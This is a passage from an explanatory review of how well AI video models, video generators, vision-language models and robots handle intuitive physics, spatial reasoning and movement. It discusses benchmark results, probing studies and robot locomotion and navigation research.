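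This is stronger evidence about the test than about physical intuition in AI. The method gives a film the same score when it runs backwards, so a broken glass reassembling itself would score the same as a glass breaking. Internò and colleagues don't claim that their networks represent physics. Their method also benefits from comparing matched clips, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have. When they instead ranked all the clips on a single scale, an impossible clip scored higher than a possible one about 82% of the time.

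### Physics or a general sense of motion

A model that scores low on surprise may still have learned some physics, since the information might be in the network without affecting the prediction error much. Researchers look for it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the network's internal values while the network's own parameters stay fixed. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The simplest probe took a weighted sum of the network's internal values. The most powerful could also compare different moments in the clip.

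On IntPhys 2, a set of four clips counted as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would get one set in six right. With the powerful probe, V-JEPA 2 got 66% of the sets right and VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, got 74%. On another benchmark, made of pairs of nearly identical clips, V-JEPA scored 48% with the simplest probe and 95% with the powerful one.

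So the pixel model contains plenty of relevant information, even though it does poorly when judged by its surprise. That weakens the idea that only abstract prediction teaches a model physics. But the large gap between probes suggests that much of the information is not in a usable form, and a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. Punzo and colleagues caution that they measured what a probe can extract, which may differ from what the model uses.

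Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, designed a test to separate a model's response to physics from its response to motion. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In some clips the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. A model that has learned how support works should have a higher prediction error when the ball falls through the platform than when it stops there, and the reverse when the platform is replaced by a gap.

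V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This looks like a correct reaction to an impossible event when the ball stops over the gap, but it is exactly wrong when the ball stops on the platform. Hristov and colleagues also used separate clips to set an error threshold above which an event would count as impossible. When they applied it to new clips, it flagged about 69% of the possible ones, including every clip in which the ball came to rest on the platform. In another set of videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered V-JEPA's error, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it.

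The ball experiment covers only one kind of event, and V-JEPA was already weak on solidity. But it is the clearest evidence that prediction error can depend on the type of motion rather than on whether the motion is possible.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested whether the error rises in the right part of the picture by marking where and when each violation became visible and counting only the error there. One V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn by three small children, scored about 80% on continuity when judged on the whole picture but 54% on the marked regions alone, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the frame. A larger model trained on ordinary internet video rose from 68% to 73% when only the marked regions were counted. The problem therefore affects some models much more than others, and a whole-picture score can't show which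 ones.

### Choosing actions by predicting their results

V-JEPA predicts video without taking actions into account, but to help a robot, a model also has to predict the effects of the robot's movements. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to turn it into V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned"), whose predictions depend on the robot's actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the robot videos were unlabeled and that the model then controlled real Franka robot arms without task-specific training.

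The model doesn't output movements directly. Someone gives it a photo of the desired result, such as a cup standing in a certain spot, and the encoder turns both this photo and the current camera image into representations. A search program then tries out many possible movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is nearest to the goal:

best action = the a that minimises ‖predictor(current state, a) − goal‖₁

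As The Decoder describes, the robot checks its new position after each move and plans again. Suppose three candidate movements lead to predicted representations at distances of 9, 4 and 6 from the goal. The robot makes the second movement, takes another picture, and repeats the search. It replans because each prediction is slightly wrong, and the errors would build up if it carried out a long plan without checking.

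Meta reports success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in unfamiliar settings, which is impressive for so little robot data. However, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) specifies that the robot worked towards given subgoals, so somebody had already divided the task into stages. Most robot models avoid the search and learn movements from demonstrations, as a later section explains.

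Planning of this kind is about future actions, but an animal or a robot can also learn from a failure by working out what it should have done. *Counterfactual World Models*, published in November 2026 by Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun, adds this ability to an existing world model. In its main example, a boat chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. The task is then to work out where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current.

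An ordinary world model can't predict how far an eastbound boat would have drifted if it had gone north in the same current, because the model predicts the average over all the currents that might have occurred. More data doesn't help. Suppose eastbound and northbound boats both drift between 0 and 1 metre. A current that moves an eastbound boat 0.9 metres might also move a northbound boat 0.9 metres, or only 0.1. Both possibilities fit the records equally well, since no boat ever makes the same trip twice in the same current.

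Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun get round this by assuming that the motor and the current act as separate forces. The correction then takes one line:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose the model predicts that heading east will take the boat 10 metres east, and heading north will take it 10 metres north. The boat heads east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south. The same current would have carried it 3 metres south if it had headed north, so the estimate for that trip is 7 metres north. Making this estimate doesn't require retraining the model or identifying the current.

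This is exact if the two effects add up, and otherwise a good approximation over short periods. Halving the duration cuts the unexplained share of the current's effect to about a quarter. In four simulated environments, the correction raised the explained share of variation in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. In 35% to 69% of cases, it also found an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that knew the simulator perfectly, but not what had actually happened, did so in 14% to 23% of cases.

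The method fails if the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as a worn motor does, or if there is sudden contact. The problem with contact is a serious limitation for household robots, because they need contact to grasp a cup or close a drawer. The method also works only in hindsight, so it can help a robot diagnose a mistake but not anticipate a current it hasn't encountered.

### Realistic paths with the wrong gravity

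Video generators are tested differently, because they have to show what happens next. Most are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a video appears. Some developers want to use them as simulators that produce training footage for robots. Interactive world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, generate frames in response to a user's commands, so a person or a robot can move around the generated scene.

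In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well video generators reproduce physical constants. They filmed objects falling, steel balls sinking through thick liquids, and blocks sliding down ramps. A model received the opening of a clip, or just a still image, and generated the rest. Software then tracked the object, fitted a curve to its positions, and calculated the gravity, friction or viscosity that would produce that motion. On real footage of free fall, this procedure gave a gravitational acceleration of 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true 9.81, so the measurements are sound.

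The generated objects usually followed believable paths, falling straight down or along a curve, but at the wrong rate. In simulated scenes of free fall, the average acceleration was 5.8 for Kling 3.0, 1.2 for Runway Gen-4.5 and −0.2 for CogVideoX, whose objects accelerated very slightly upwards. Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 averaged 10.5, close to the correct value, but with a spread of nearly 4 either way. With real footage as input, its average fell to 4.8.

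Slow motion could explain some of this. A fall shown at half speed appears to have a quarter of normal gravity, and generators that start from a still image have no moving footage from which to infer the clip's speed. But slow motion can't explain objects that accelerate upwards, and it doesn't easily explain why the same model gave very different accelerations to the same object on the same path.

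The models found liquids even harder. Most barely distinguished between them, even though honey is more than ten times as thick as glycerine. The models did better with friction, at least for materials as different as rubber and plastic.

WorldBench also tests more everyday expectations by comparing the generated positions of objects with the correct ones. The models did well with a ball rolling down a ramp but had more trouble when the ball hit a block at the bottom. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that the training videos contained many rolling balls but few blocked ramps. *PhyGround* (2026) includes a collection of failures with clips from Cosmos 2.5 and Google's Veo 3.1, and every human judge agreed that each clip broke the physical law in question.

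Researchers disagree about whether such footage shows that a model has learned physics. Optimists argue that a model couldn't produce convincing new scenes without learning how the world works, and OpenAI described video generators as "world simulators" as early as 2024. Sceptics answer that a generator trained on videos of thousands of dropped balls can imitate their paths without having learned anything about gravity. Such a generator should do worse on unusual events, as happened with the blocked ramp. An earlier study by Kang and colleagues supports this view. Even larger generators failed to extend simple mechanics beyond their training examples, and instead copied the nearest one.

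### What a generator represents but does not show

Some researchers reply that a generator may represent more physics internally than its videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* by running three generators in reverse. They took finished videos, some physically possible and some impossible, and traced each one back step by step to the noise the model would have generated it from. At each step they recorded the network's internal activity, and they trained simple probes to tell from it whether the video was possible.

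Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes were right about 81% of the time for the best generator, WAN-1.3B, and 71% of the time for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes applied to the compressed video that the generator takes as input did no better than chance, so the network must have computed the information itself. In a simpler set of videos, probes could also recover a ball's launch position and speed.

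*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) similarly found that probes could read the value of gravity precisely from the activity inside three generators, even though the input didn't reveal it.

These results are good evidence that video generators learn more than surface appearance, but they don't show that the models' intuitive physics is as good as people's. On the harder IntPhys 2, the probes of Esmati and colleagues reached only 55% to 68%. Punzo and colleagues also probed a generator and found that it did worse than V-JEPA and VideoMAE with the powerful probe. Differences in method may explain why the two studies' results differ, because small changes in procedure can greatly affect accuracy. When Esmati and colleagues traced the videos back in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the reconstructed videos still looked fine.

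To test whether the generator uses this information, Esmati and colleagues disrupted one layer at a time and measured how much less plausible the resulting videos became. In the best generator, disrupting the early layers reduced plausibility most, but the probes worked best on much deeper layers. The information that is easiest to read may therefore not be what shapes the video.

Researchers can still use it. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) added a small checker that scores the network's activity partway through generation and steers the output towards more plausible videos, without retraining the generator. *Proprio* (2026) uses a signal from the generator's own noise removal to adjust the starting noise, with no separate checker. This improved physical accuracy more than feedback from a vision-language model did.

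Both methods suggest that existing generators could produce better footage. Until they do, their hidden knowledge of physics is little help to a robot that trains on their videos. If cups fall too slowly in those videos, the robot will learn to reach for them too late.

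## Physical and spatial questions put to vision-language models

Researchers have to test a video model indirectly, through its prediction errors or the footage it generates. They can show a vision-language model a picture or a clip and ask what will happen next, how fast something is moving, or which way leads out. The answers are hard to interpret, though. These models were trained on a lot of text about falling objects and city streets, so a right answer may come from a good guess or a remembered fact instead of the scene.

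### Chain reactions in matched pairs

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on 854 drawings of chain reactions. In each, someone pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms such as seesaws, pendulums and rows of dominoes. Other people stand or lie along the way, and any moving object that touches them kills them. The model gets the rules, including gravity and the densities of stone and wood, and must work out who dies. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

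The drawings form 427 pairs. The pictures in each pair differ in one measurement, such as the width of a pit, and that difference decides whether a particular person lives. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a spiked seesaw. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and the spikes kill the person underneath. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw stays put. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the wrong outcome for both pictures.

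Pairs expose guessing because a model that always answers "dies" will be right about the deciding person in 50% of pictures but will never get both pictures of a pair right. Without the pairs, some models would have looked quite competent. The four Claude models that answered every question were right 85% to 90% of the time about people whose fate was the same in both pictures, but only 57% to 61% of the time about the deciding person. They gave identical answers to both pictures in at least half of the pairs and got everyone's fate right in both pictures in only 15% or 16%. The best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, were right about the deciding person 75% of the time and got both pictures right in about 40% of pairs.

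Ferrara did not test people, who might not do much better. The two members of each pair sit on either side of a tipping point, where a noisy mental simulation predicts each outcome about half the time. Someone glancing at the seesaw would struggle to tell which way it would tip. The results are good evidence that models don't reliably work out close cases, even with unlimited time and a grid to measure from, but weaker evidence that their intuitive physics is worse than a person's.

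### Measuring from video

Asking for a number is another way to make guessing harder. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, wrote 3,355 questions about the size, speed or acceleration of moving objects in 569 short videos. Each question supplies one real measurement, and the model has to get the rest from the picture:

real speed = (real size ÷ size in pixels) × speed in pixels per second

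Suppose a billiard ball is 5.7 cm across and spans 19 pixels, so each pixel represents 0.3 cm. If the ball crosses 400 pixels in a second, its speed is 120 cm per second. For objects that move towards or away from the camera, the question also includes their depth.

Answers earn partial credit based on how many of ten tolerances they meet. The loosest allows an error of just under 90%, and the strictest just under 5%. For a car that is 3 metres long, an answer of 3.1 metres earns full marks, 3.75 earns 70% and 31 earns nothing.

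An open question like this has no fixed chance level, but the researchers approximated one by removing the video. The models still did reasonably well, evidently because they knew how big and how fast such things usually are, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026). They did terribly in another trial, which told them to assume that a car was 6,000 metres long and asked for its width. If the car in the picture is 2.5 times as long as it is wide, the answer is 2,400 metres. People also rely on knowing the usual width of a car, and it is useful, but it can't show how fast a particular car is going. The models in the study included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are about a year old.

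*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models and let them search the web and run code. Its 410 questions are about 200 videos of things such as sports, bicycle repair, collisions and flowing liquids. To find the kinetic energy of a mechanic's moving hand, for example, a model has to estimate the hand's speed from the video, look up what a hand weighs and apply the right formula. The best of the six models, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 50.4% with partial credit, and GPT-5.5 scored 44.4%.

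The scores are low, but few people could answer these questions by eye either. Only 146 of the questions require the model to take a missing measurement from the video. The test therefore mostly measures applied physics, and only partly the physical intuition that a cat or a child has.

### Turning a video into a simulation

People often learn how heavy or slippery something is by watching it move. Physion++ tests whether models can do the same. Each video clip shows objects whose motion reveals their mass, friction or bounciness. The clip stops before the outcome, and the model predicts whether two objects will touch. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 384 of these clips. Random guessing scored 49.0%. Seeing the clips barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 49.7% without them and 51.6% with them. GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%.

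Yang and colleagues then built a system, PhysMind, that turns a clip into a simulation the model can run:

1. A tracking program follows each object through the clip, and a vision-language model notes its colour, material and shape.
2. Other programs estimate depth, build a three-dimensional model of each object, and work out its position and orientation in every frame.
3. A fitting program searches for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and masses that best reproduce the recorded motion.
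4. The vision-language model reads the question and decides whether to inspect the simulation, continue it past the end of the clip, or change something and run it again. It answers from the result.

Collisions follow a standard formula for the impulse, the momentum that passes from one object to the other:

impulse = (1 + bounciness) × closing speed ÷ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Suppose a 1 kg ball rolling at 2 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg ball, and the bounciness is 0.5. The impulse is 1.5 × 2 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so the first ball slows to 0.5 metres per second and the second rolls off at 1.5. If both balls weighed 2 kg, the impulse would double but the speeds would be the same. The motion in a video of a collision can therefore reveal only the ratio of the two masses, and PhysMind has to estimate the masses themselves from how the objects look.

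The simulation helped most on questions about what would have happened under different conditions, such as with one object removed. Yang and colleagues tested these with CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of simple colliding shapes, and PhysMind scored 70.6% against 51.3% for GPT-5.5 alone. But GPT-5.5 did better without a simulation when it only had to predict what would happen next, scoring 85.7% against PhysMind's 67.0%. On Physion++, PhysMind scored 59.6%, getting six more of the 384 clips right than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be luck. A simulation's accuracy depends on the masses and frictions it is given, and a few seconds of video may not be enough to estimate them well.

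Newer models are also weak at prediction. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 put shuffled video frames in the right order 91% of the time, but chose the right outcome of an unfinished clip only 59% of the time and the right outcome under changed conditions 50% of the time. The last two scores were the highest of any model tested, up from 48% and 37% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, ordering improved from 41% to 83% while prediction stayed at about 47%. The questions about changed conditions are less reliable than the others because no video shows what would have happened. Instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and ranked the possible answers, and people then checked them.

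### Finding the way

The best-known test of spatial cognition in these models is SPACE, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues based on experiments with animals and people. A model watches a video walk through one of ten environments and then answers questions about the layout. Other tasks use single objects or small arrangements of them. The results from 2024's models were poor:

| Task, shown as images | Chance | People | GPT-4o |
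|---|---|---|---|
| Point towards a landmark out of view | 25% | 83% | 32% |
| Judge distances between landmarks | 25% | 83% | 37% |
| Choose the correct map | 25% | 97% | 33% |
| Recognise a rotated shape | 25% | 79% | 33% |
| Imagine the view from another position | 25% | 80% | 27% |

In the short-cut task, the model watches a video of a roundabout route to a goal, then has to steer there by a shorter route it has never seen. A path twice as long as necessary earns half marks. GPT-4o scored 6% with first-person views and 26% with a simplified overhead map. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that such models fall short of animals. Their results better support the claim that the models fall short of people, since rats also usually miss the short cut in Tolman's maze.

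Later models have improved but still score below people. On a test of spatial imagery described in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), the best model score rose from 36% to 50%, achieved by GPT-5.2, while people scored about 79%. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports 61% for GPT-5.4 and 88% for people on a broader set of tasks.

Vision-language models still make spatial errors on video from a moving camera. In one example from *Spatial4D-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 planned a robot's route to a bedroom and confidently stated that a right turn would line the robot up with the door, although the bedroom was on the left. *KilometerVision* (2026) tested models on videos of journeys through cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on incorrectly memorised landmark coordinates, and none of the models used path integration, which tracks position by adding up turns and distances travelled.

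Models do better when the same kind of problem is given as text. In *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro completely solved several navigation tasks, including some with routes of any length, though it still made mistakes when assembling blocks in three dimensions. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* used 80 questions about layouts, visibility and coordinates, given as text and scene data without pictures. GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and two other models reached at least 90%, but all 16 models failed a question that required the direction of a step to the left. Many errors of this kind come from mixing up the sign conventions of 3D software rather than from losing track of position.

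A high score on mazes can conceal a model's reliance on written reasoning. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) asked models in March 2026 to find the shortest path through 100 mazes shown as pictures. GPT-5.4 solved 91, and GPT-5.5, added the next month, solved 96. The models whose reasoning was visible wrote the maze out as rows of text, marking each square as wall or open, and tried one route after another in words, backing up whenever they hit a wall. Without this written reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes and GPT-5.5 solved 15, eight of which were almost empty.

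In a smaller trial, Rodríguez Salgado told the models to follow the path by eye and not to write out a grid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one out anyway. On ten much larger mazes, GPT-5.5 answered only four correctly, and three of those four mazes had no route. It reached its output limit on two others.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model that answers a physical question wrongly may have misread the scene, not known the physics, or failed to combine the two. These causes need different remedies, and several experiments separate them by supplying what the model may lack, one element at a time.

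Misreading is a large part of the problem for some models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the 100 mazes from pictures but 90 when Rodríguez Salgado gave it the correct grid as text. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, ran a more thorough experiment with exam problems in physics and geometry. Five models attempted each problem in five ways:

- with the text alone
- with the original diagram
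- with the model's own description of the diagram
- with a description the model wrote after seeing the question
- with a description written by a person

When given a human description instead of the diagram, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had gotten wrong with the diagram, so misreading had probably caused most of those failures. The other four models solved only 7% to 19% of the problems they had missed, so reading the diagrams more accurately would not have helped them much. In geometry, the rates ranged from 33% to 58%. Some of these gains would have appeared if the models had just tried again. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

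A diagram could even do harm. On one set of physics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B failed 46% of those it had solved without the picture.

But misreading the drawings explains little of the failure on chain reactions. When Ferrara replaced the drawings with exact coordinates, the three Claude 5.5 models improved by at most 6 percentage points.

A lack of physics knowledge is the least likely cause of these errors, at least in strong models. In TriPhysBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.5 earned at least 90% of the marks for choosing the right formula but only 42% to 59% for identifying the quantities to put in it. An AI judge awarded these marks, but a second AI judge from another company ranked the models in the same order.

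*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) studied six language models on 46 written tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. It used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a calm lake or ploughed earth reflects sunlight, to estimate which artificial neurons mattered most for each task, and then disrupted the top 0.1%. Disrupting the neurons behind one physical task lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 16.0%, compared with 4.1% on tasks in other areas. The models still wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions about the physical world.

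Language models seem to use partly separate components for physical questions, much as the human brain has regions that respond to physical events. The models averaged 81% on the physical tasks. But these were written questions, and answering that a lake reflects sunlight is very different from judging whether a glass is about to slide off a tray.

The remaining explanation, that the models fail to combine what they see with what they know, is probably the main cause in DominoBench. Ferrara gave the models increasingly specific hints. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 which step decided the outcome raised its accuracy on the deciding person only from 59% to 65% in a subset of 124 pictures. Writing out the calculation for it, with the numbers it needed, raised accuracy to 91%. This last hint doesn't isolate the cause perfectly, because it includes facts that a still picture can't show, such as a ball's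 speed on arrival. GPT-6 Astra, which was better to begin with, improved only from 75% to 80% on the full set.

### What practice changes

If models know the physics but don't apply it, practice might help. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on pictures of block towers. One version learned by trial and error, proposing a move and receiving a reward based on how stable the resulting tower was. Another learned from examples of the right answer.

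Both methods produced models that did very well on the task they were trained on. After 10,000 steps, the trial-and-error model judged 94% of new towers correctly and the other model 97%. When the task was to slide a misplaced top block back to the centre, both earned almost the maximum reward of 20. But the same models earned slightly less than zero when the block lay on the floor beside the tower, although they only had to move it sideways to the centre. On photographs of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, which was better than chance but worse than people.

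Learning by trial and error had no clear advantage. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI lacks physical intuition because it never gets to act, since the models mostly saw a single picture and made a single move. A version that saw the results of two earlier moves also failed to transfer what it had learned, but that is far less interaction than a child gets in an afternoon. The models were small too, with at most 32 billion parameters.

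Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could read a tower's stability from the untrained model's internal activity much more accurately than the model could judge it, so some of the needed information was there before any training. They warn that a few pixels near the middle of the picture may give the answer away, so this doesn't prove that the model understood support. But it fits the other evidence that models often fail to use the information they have. Training also transferred slightly between tasks. An older model that had been trained to move blocks learned to judge stability in fewer steps than one that hadn't.

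Training on complete solutions looks more promising. Sun and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at TriPhysBench questions, including the searches and calculations. On unseen videos, it scored 58.2%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5. Because the new questions were of the same types as the training questions, this result shows that a model can learn to solve such problems more reliably, but not that it would do better on other kinds of physical problems, such as a leaning pile of plates.

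### Whether slow calculation counts as intuition

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a correct answer that a model reaches by writing thousands of words. Rodríguez Salgado argues that high maze scores aren't evidence of human-like spatial understanding, because the models search for a path by writing text, and they write more as the maze grows. He says people, by contrast, trace even a large maze in seconds, although he didn't time anyone.

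One reply is that people also work step by step, at least when they simulate a scene in their heads. If that counts as intuition, a machine's reasoning can't be ruled out as intuition just because it is sequential. Careful calculation can also be more accurate than intuition, as with the delicately balanced tower that people wrongly expected to fall.

But the models solve mazes slowly and by reasoning in words, so this isn't physical intuition. At the setting that solved 96 mazes, GPT-5.5 took an average of 29 seconds per maze, which is fast enough to plan a delivery route but far too slow to dodge a falling box. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also came almost entirely from better written reasoning. With that reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only three more mazes than GPT-5.4.

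Calculation also can't completely replace intuition, because it has to start from a correct reading of the scene. When Snap gave models more time to reason about its spatial questions, none of the five it compared improved, and two did slightly worse. A model that has confused left with right will usually keep reasoning from that mistake.

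## Moving through a furnished room

A cat walks into a living room where someone has moved the furniture. It slips between an armchair and a coffee table, climbs onto the sofa and jumps up to a shelf. The trip takes a few seconds and calls on at least six abilities:

- perceiving free space, such as the gap beside the armchair
- judging whether its body will fit through the gap and whether the shelf will hold it
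- updating its remembered map, since the sofa used to stand by the window
- choosing a route
- balancing on a soft cushion, in the air and on landing
- recovering if a paw slips

Most of this is spatial cognition, but balancing and recovering are sensorimotor skills, and judging the shelf takes intuitive physics. In the maze and video tests, a model only had to answer questions about space, while the cat has to move through it and falls if it misjudges the shelf.

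Engineers have built machines that do most of these things well, though rarely all in one robot. General-purpose language models can now control robots too, but their success depends heavily on how much of the work other software does.

### How robots learn to walk

Robot makers used to program balance by hand. Figure's code for balance and coordination ran to 109,504 lines before the company replaced it with a neural network trained in simulation, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Most legged robots now learn to walk by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an earlier robot learned. The procedure has four steps:

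1. A simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, all under the control of a single policy. At first they mostly fall over.
2. Each copy earns a reward for moving as it should.
3. A training program adjusts the policy to make the better-rewarded movements more likely, and the copies try again.
4. Engineers load the finished policy onto the real robot, with no further training.

In this way, Figure's robot got years of simulated practice in a few hours.

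The reward can be quite simple. A common formula for matching a commanded speed, in metres per second, is:

reward = exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² ÷ 0.25)

If the command is to walk at 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 0.9 earns a reward of 0.96, one moving at 0.5 earns 0.37, and one standing still earns 0.02. Other terms usually penalise things like falling or wasting energy.

Loading the policy onto a real robot is the risky step, because no simulator is perfectly accurate. If the simulated floor always grips like rubber, the robot may learn a stride that slips on tiles. Engineers therefore vary the physics between simulated copies of the robot, a technique called domain randomisation. Figure gave each virtual robot different physical properties, varied the terrain and the response of the motors, and added trips, slips and shoves. One policy had to cope with all of this, so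 it will probably cope with a real floor too, if that floor falls within the range it has practised on.

The same training teaches a robot to recover from a slip. Fox News' *China's compact humanoid robot shows off balance and flips* describes footage in which someone shoves a dancing humanoid just under 1.2 metres tall, and it regains its rhythm within seconds. Such footage doesn't show how often the robot falls, but the ability to recover is no longer rare.

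Randomisation only covers what engineers think to vary. A robot from Fauna Robotics, a start-up now owned by Amazon, could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one very rough, high-friction carpet. Understanding Robots reports that the company then bought a lot of carpets.

Training a humanoid robot to walk at a basic level now takes little computing time. *nanoG1*, one developer's project, trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, without using recordings of people walking. The project's first successful run had taken 6.1 hours, and six days of work on the simulator and the training method made training 375 times faster. Running has also improved quickly. The fastest robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took more than 20 seconds over 100 metres, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots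 won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), and a year later the fastest took less than nine.

### Getting up onto the shelf

A robot can walk blind, sensing only its own joints and movement, and can manage slopes and even stairs because it can feel each step and adjust. But *DAWN* (2026) explains that a blind robot fails at gaps and high steps because it has to know about them before it reaches them. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) gives the example of vaulting onto a box. A blind policy might reproduce the vault perfectly in open space, but it can't adjust its take-off or hand placement to the box's height and distance.

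Researchers therefore add a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, and simulate the camera too. *PUMA* (2026) trained a four-legged robot in 2,048 simulated environments on one graphics processor. The gaps grew wider and the platforms higher during training. The researchers also delayed the simulated camera images by random amounts, as happens on real robots. The finished policy makes 50 decisions a second on the robot's own computer, but the camera delivers only ten depth images a second, so the robot has to rely on its sense of its own body between images.

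Four-legged robots that can see have progressed from climbing obstacles 1.5 times their own height to jumps of more than twice their height, according to *DAWN*. Humanoids can also do parkour. In November 2026, *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* reported tests of a policy trained entirely in simulation and then run on a real humanoid, the Noetix E1. The robot had to cross each obstacle and land stably without help. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at single obstacles of three heights, and in four of five courses that mixed them.

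On the failed course, the robot suddenly changed direction, then started a cartwheel-like movement on a low platform, although that movement was meant for obstacles of medium height. The original problem may have been misjudging the platform's height rather than keeping balance. The test also provides little evidence about how the robot would handle unfamiliar furniture, because even in the trials meant to go beyond the training conditions, obstacle heights were only 1 to 3 cm outside the training range.

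An animal needs to know its own strength to judge whether it can reach a shelf. A policy learns its robot's strength from the simulator, so it will misjudge that strength if the simulator is wrong. *PROOF* (2026), another parkour study, used a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot whose maker lists a maximum joint torque of 45 newton metres. With that limit in the simulator, the policy transferred badly to the real robot in vigorous movements. It transferred much better when the limit was lowered to 30, presumably because the real motors couldn't deliver the full 45 during a leap. The real Go2 could then jump gaps and climb platforms, although it failed more often as they got bigger.

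These experiments don't address whether the shelf will hold. Their obstacles are difficult because of their height, width and steepness, all of which a depth camera can measure. But the camera can't tell a shelf screwed to the wall from a plank resting on two loose brackets. A cat can't see the screws either, and it may test the shelf with a paw or misjudge whether it will hold.

### Finding a way through

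Purpose-built robots keep track of a room using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). A laser scanner or camera measures the distance to the surrounding surfaces. Software then shifts the new measurements over the existing map until the two line up. This gives the robot's position, and the software adds anything new to the map. If someone has moved the sofa, the walls still match, so the robot can work out its position and record the sofa in its new place.

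The robot can then choose a route by treating its map as a grid and searching for a short path through the free squares. To make sure it fits, the software adds half the robot's width to the edge of every obstacle and plans as though the robot were a single point. A robot 60 cm wide can go through a 70 cm gap with 5 cm to spare on each side. In a room with a flat floor, these methods let a robot do four of the things the cat does without a language model or any other neural network: see the free space, judge whether it fits, update its map and choose a route.

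How well does this work outside the laboratory? Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed published demonstrations and commercial deployments and sorted robot tasks into five levels of readiness:

| Level | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task; core abilities unproven even in controlled settings |
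| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, in a limited area or under limited conditions |
| Production deployment | Proven economic value, at the safety and quality the field requires |

They found navigation to be the most mature of their three domains, ahead of industrial and household work, and put underwater navigation at the highest level. Hydrus, a commercial vehicle, works at depths of up to 300 metres and inspects sites that would otherwise need divers. Delivering food and carrying a person through a large building both reached the pilot level. Wheeled delivery robots already serve paying customers in parts of several cities, although they occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

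Carrying a person through a building got a high rating based on what several robots could do, though no single robot had done the whole job. Autonomous wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, but they may be following fixed routes. Other robots find their own way around multi-floor hospitals while carrying goods, and still others have opened doors in research settings.

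Rivière and Denain attribute navigation's lead over manipulation to its greater tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also doesn't usually require managing contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

This explanation also shows why the cat's trip is harder than a delivery. The cat can make small errors while crossing the carpet, but if it jumps 10 cm short of the shelf, it ends up on the floor.

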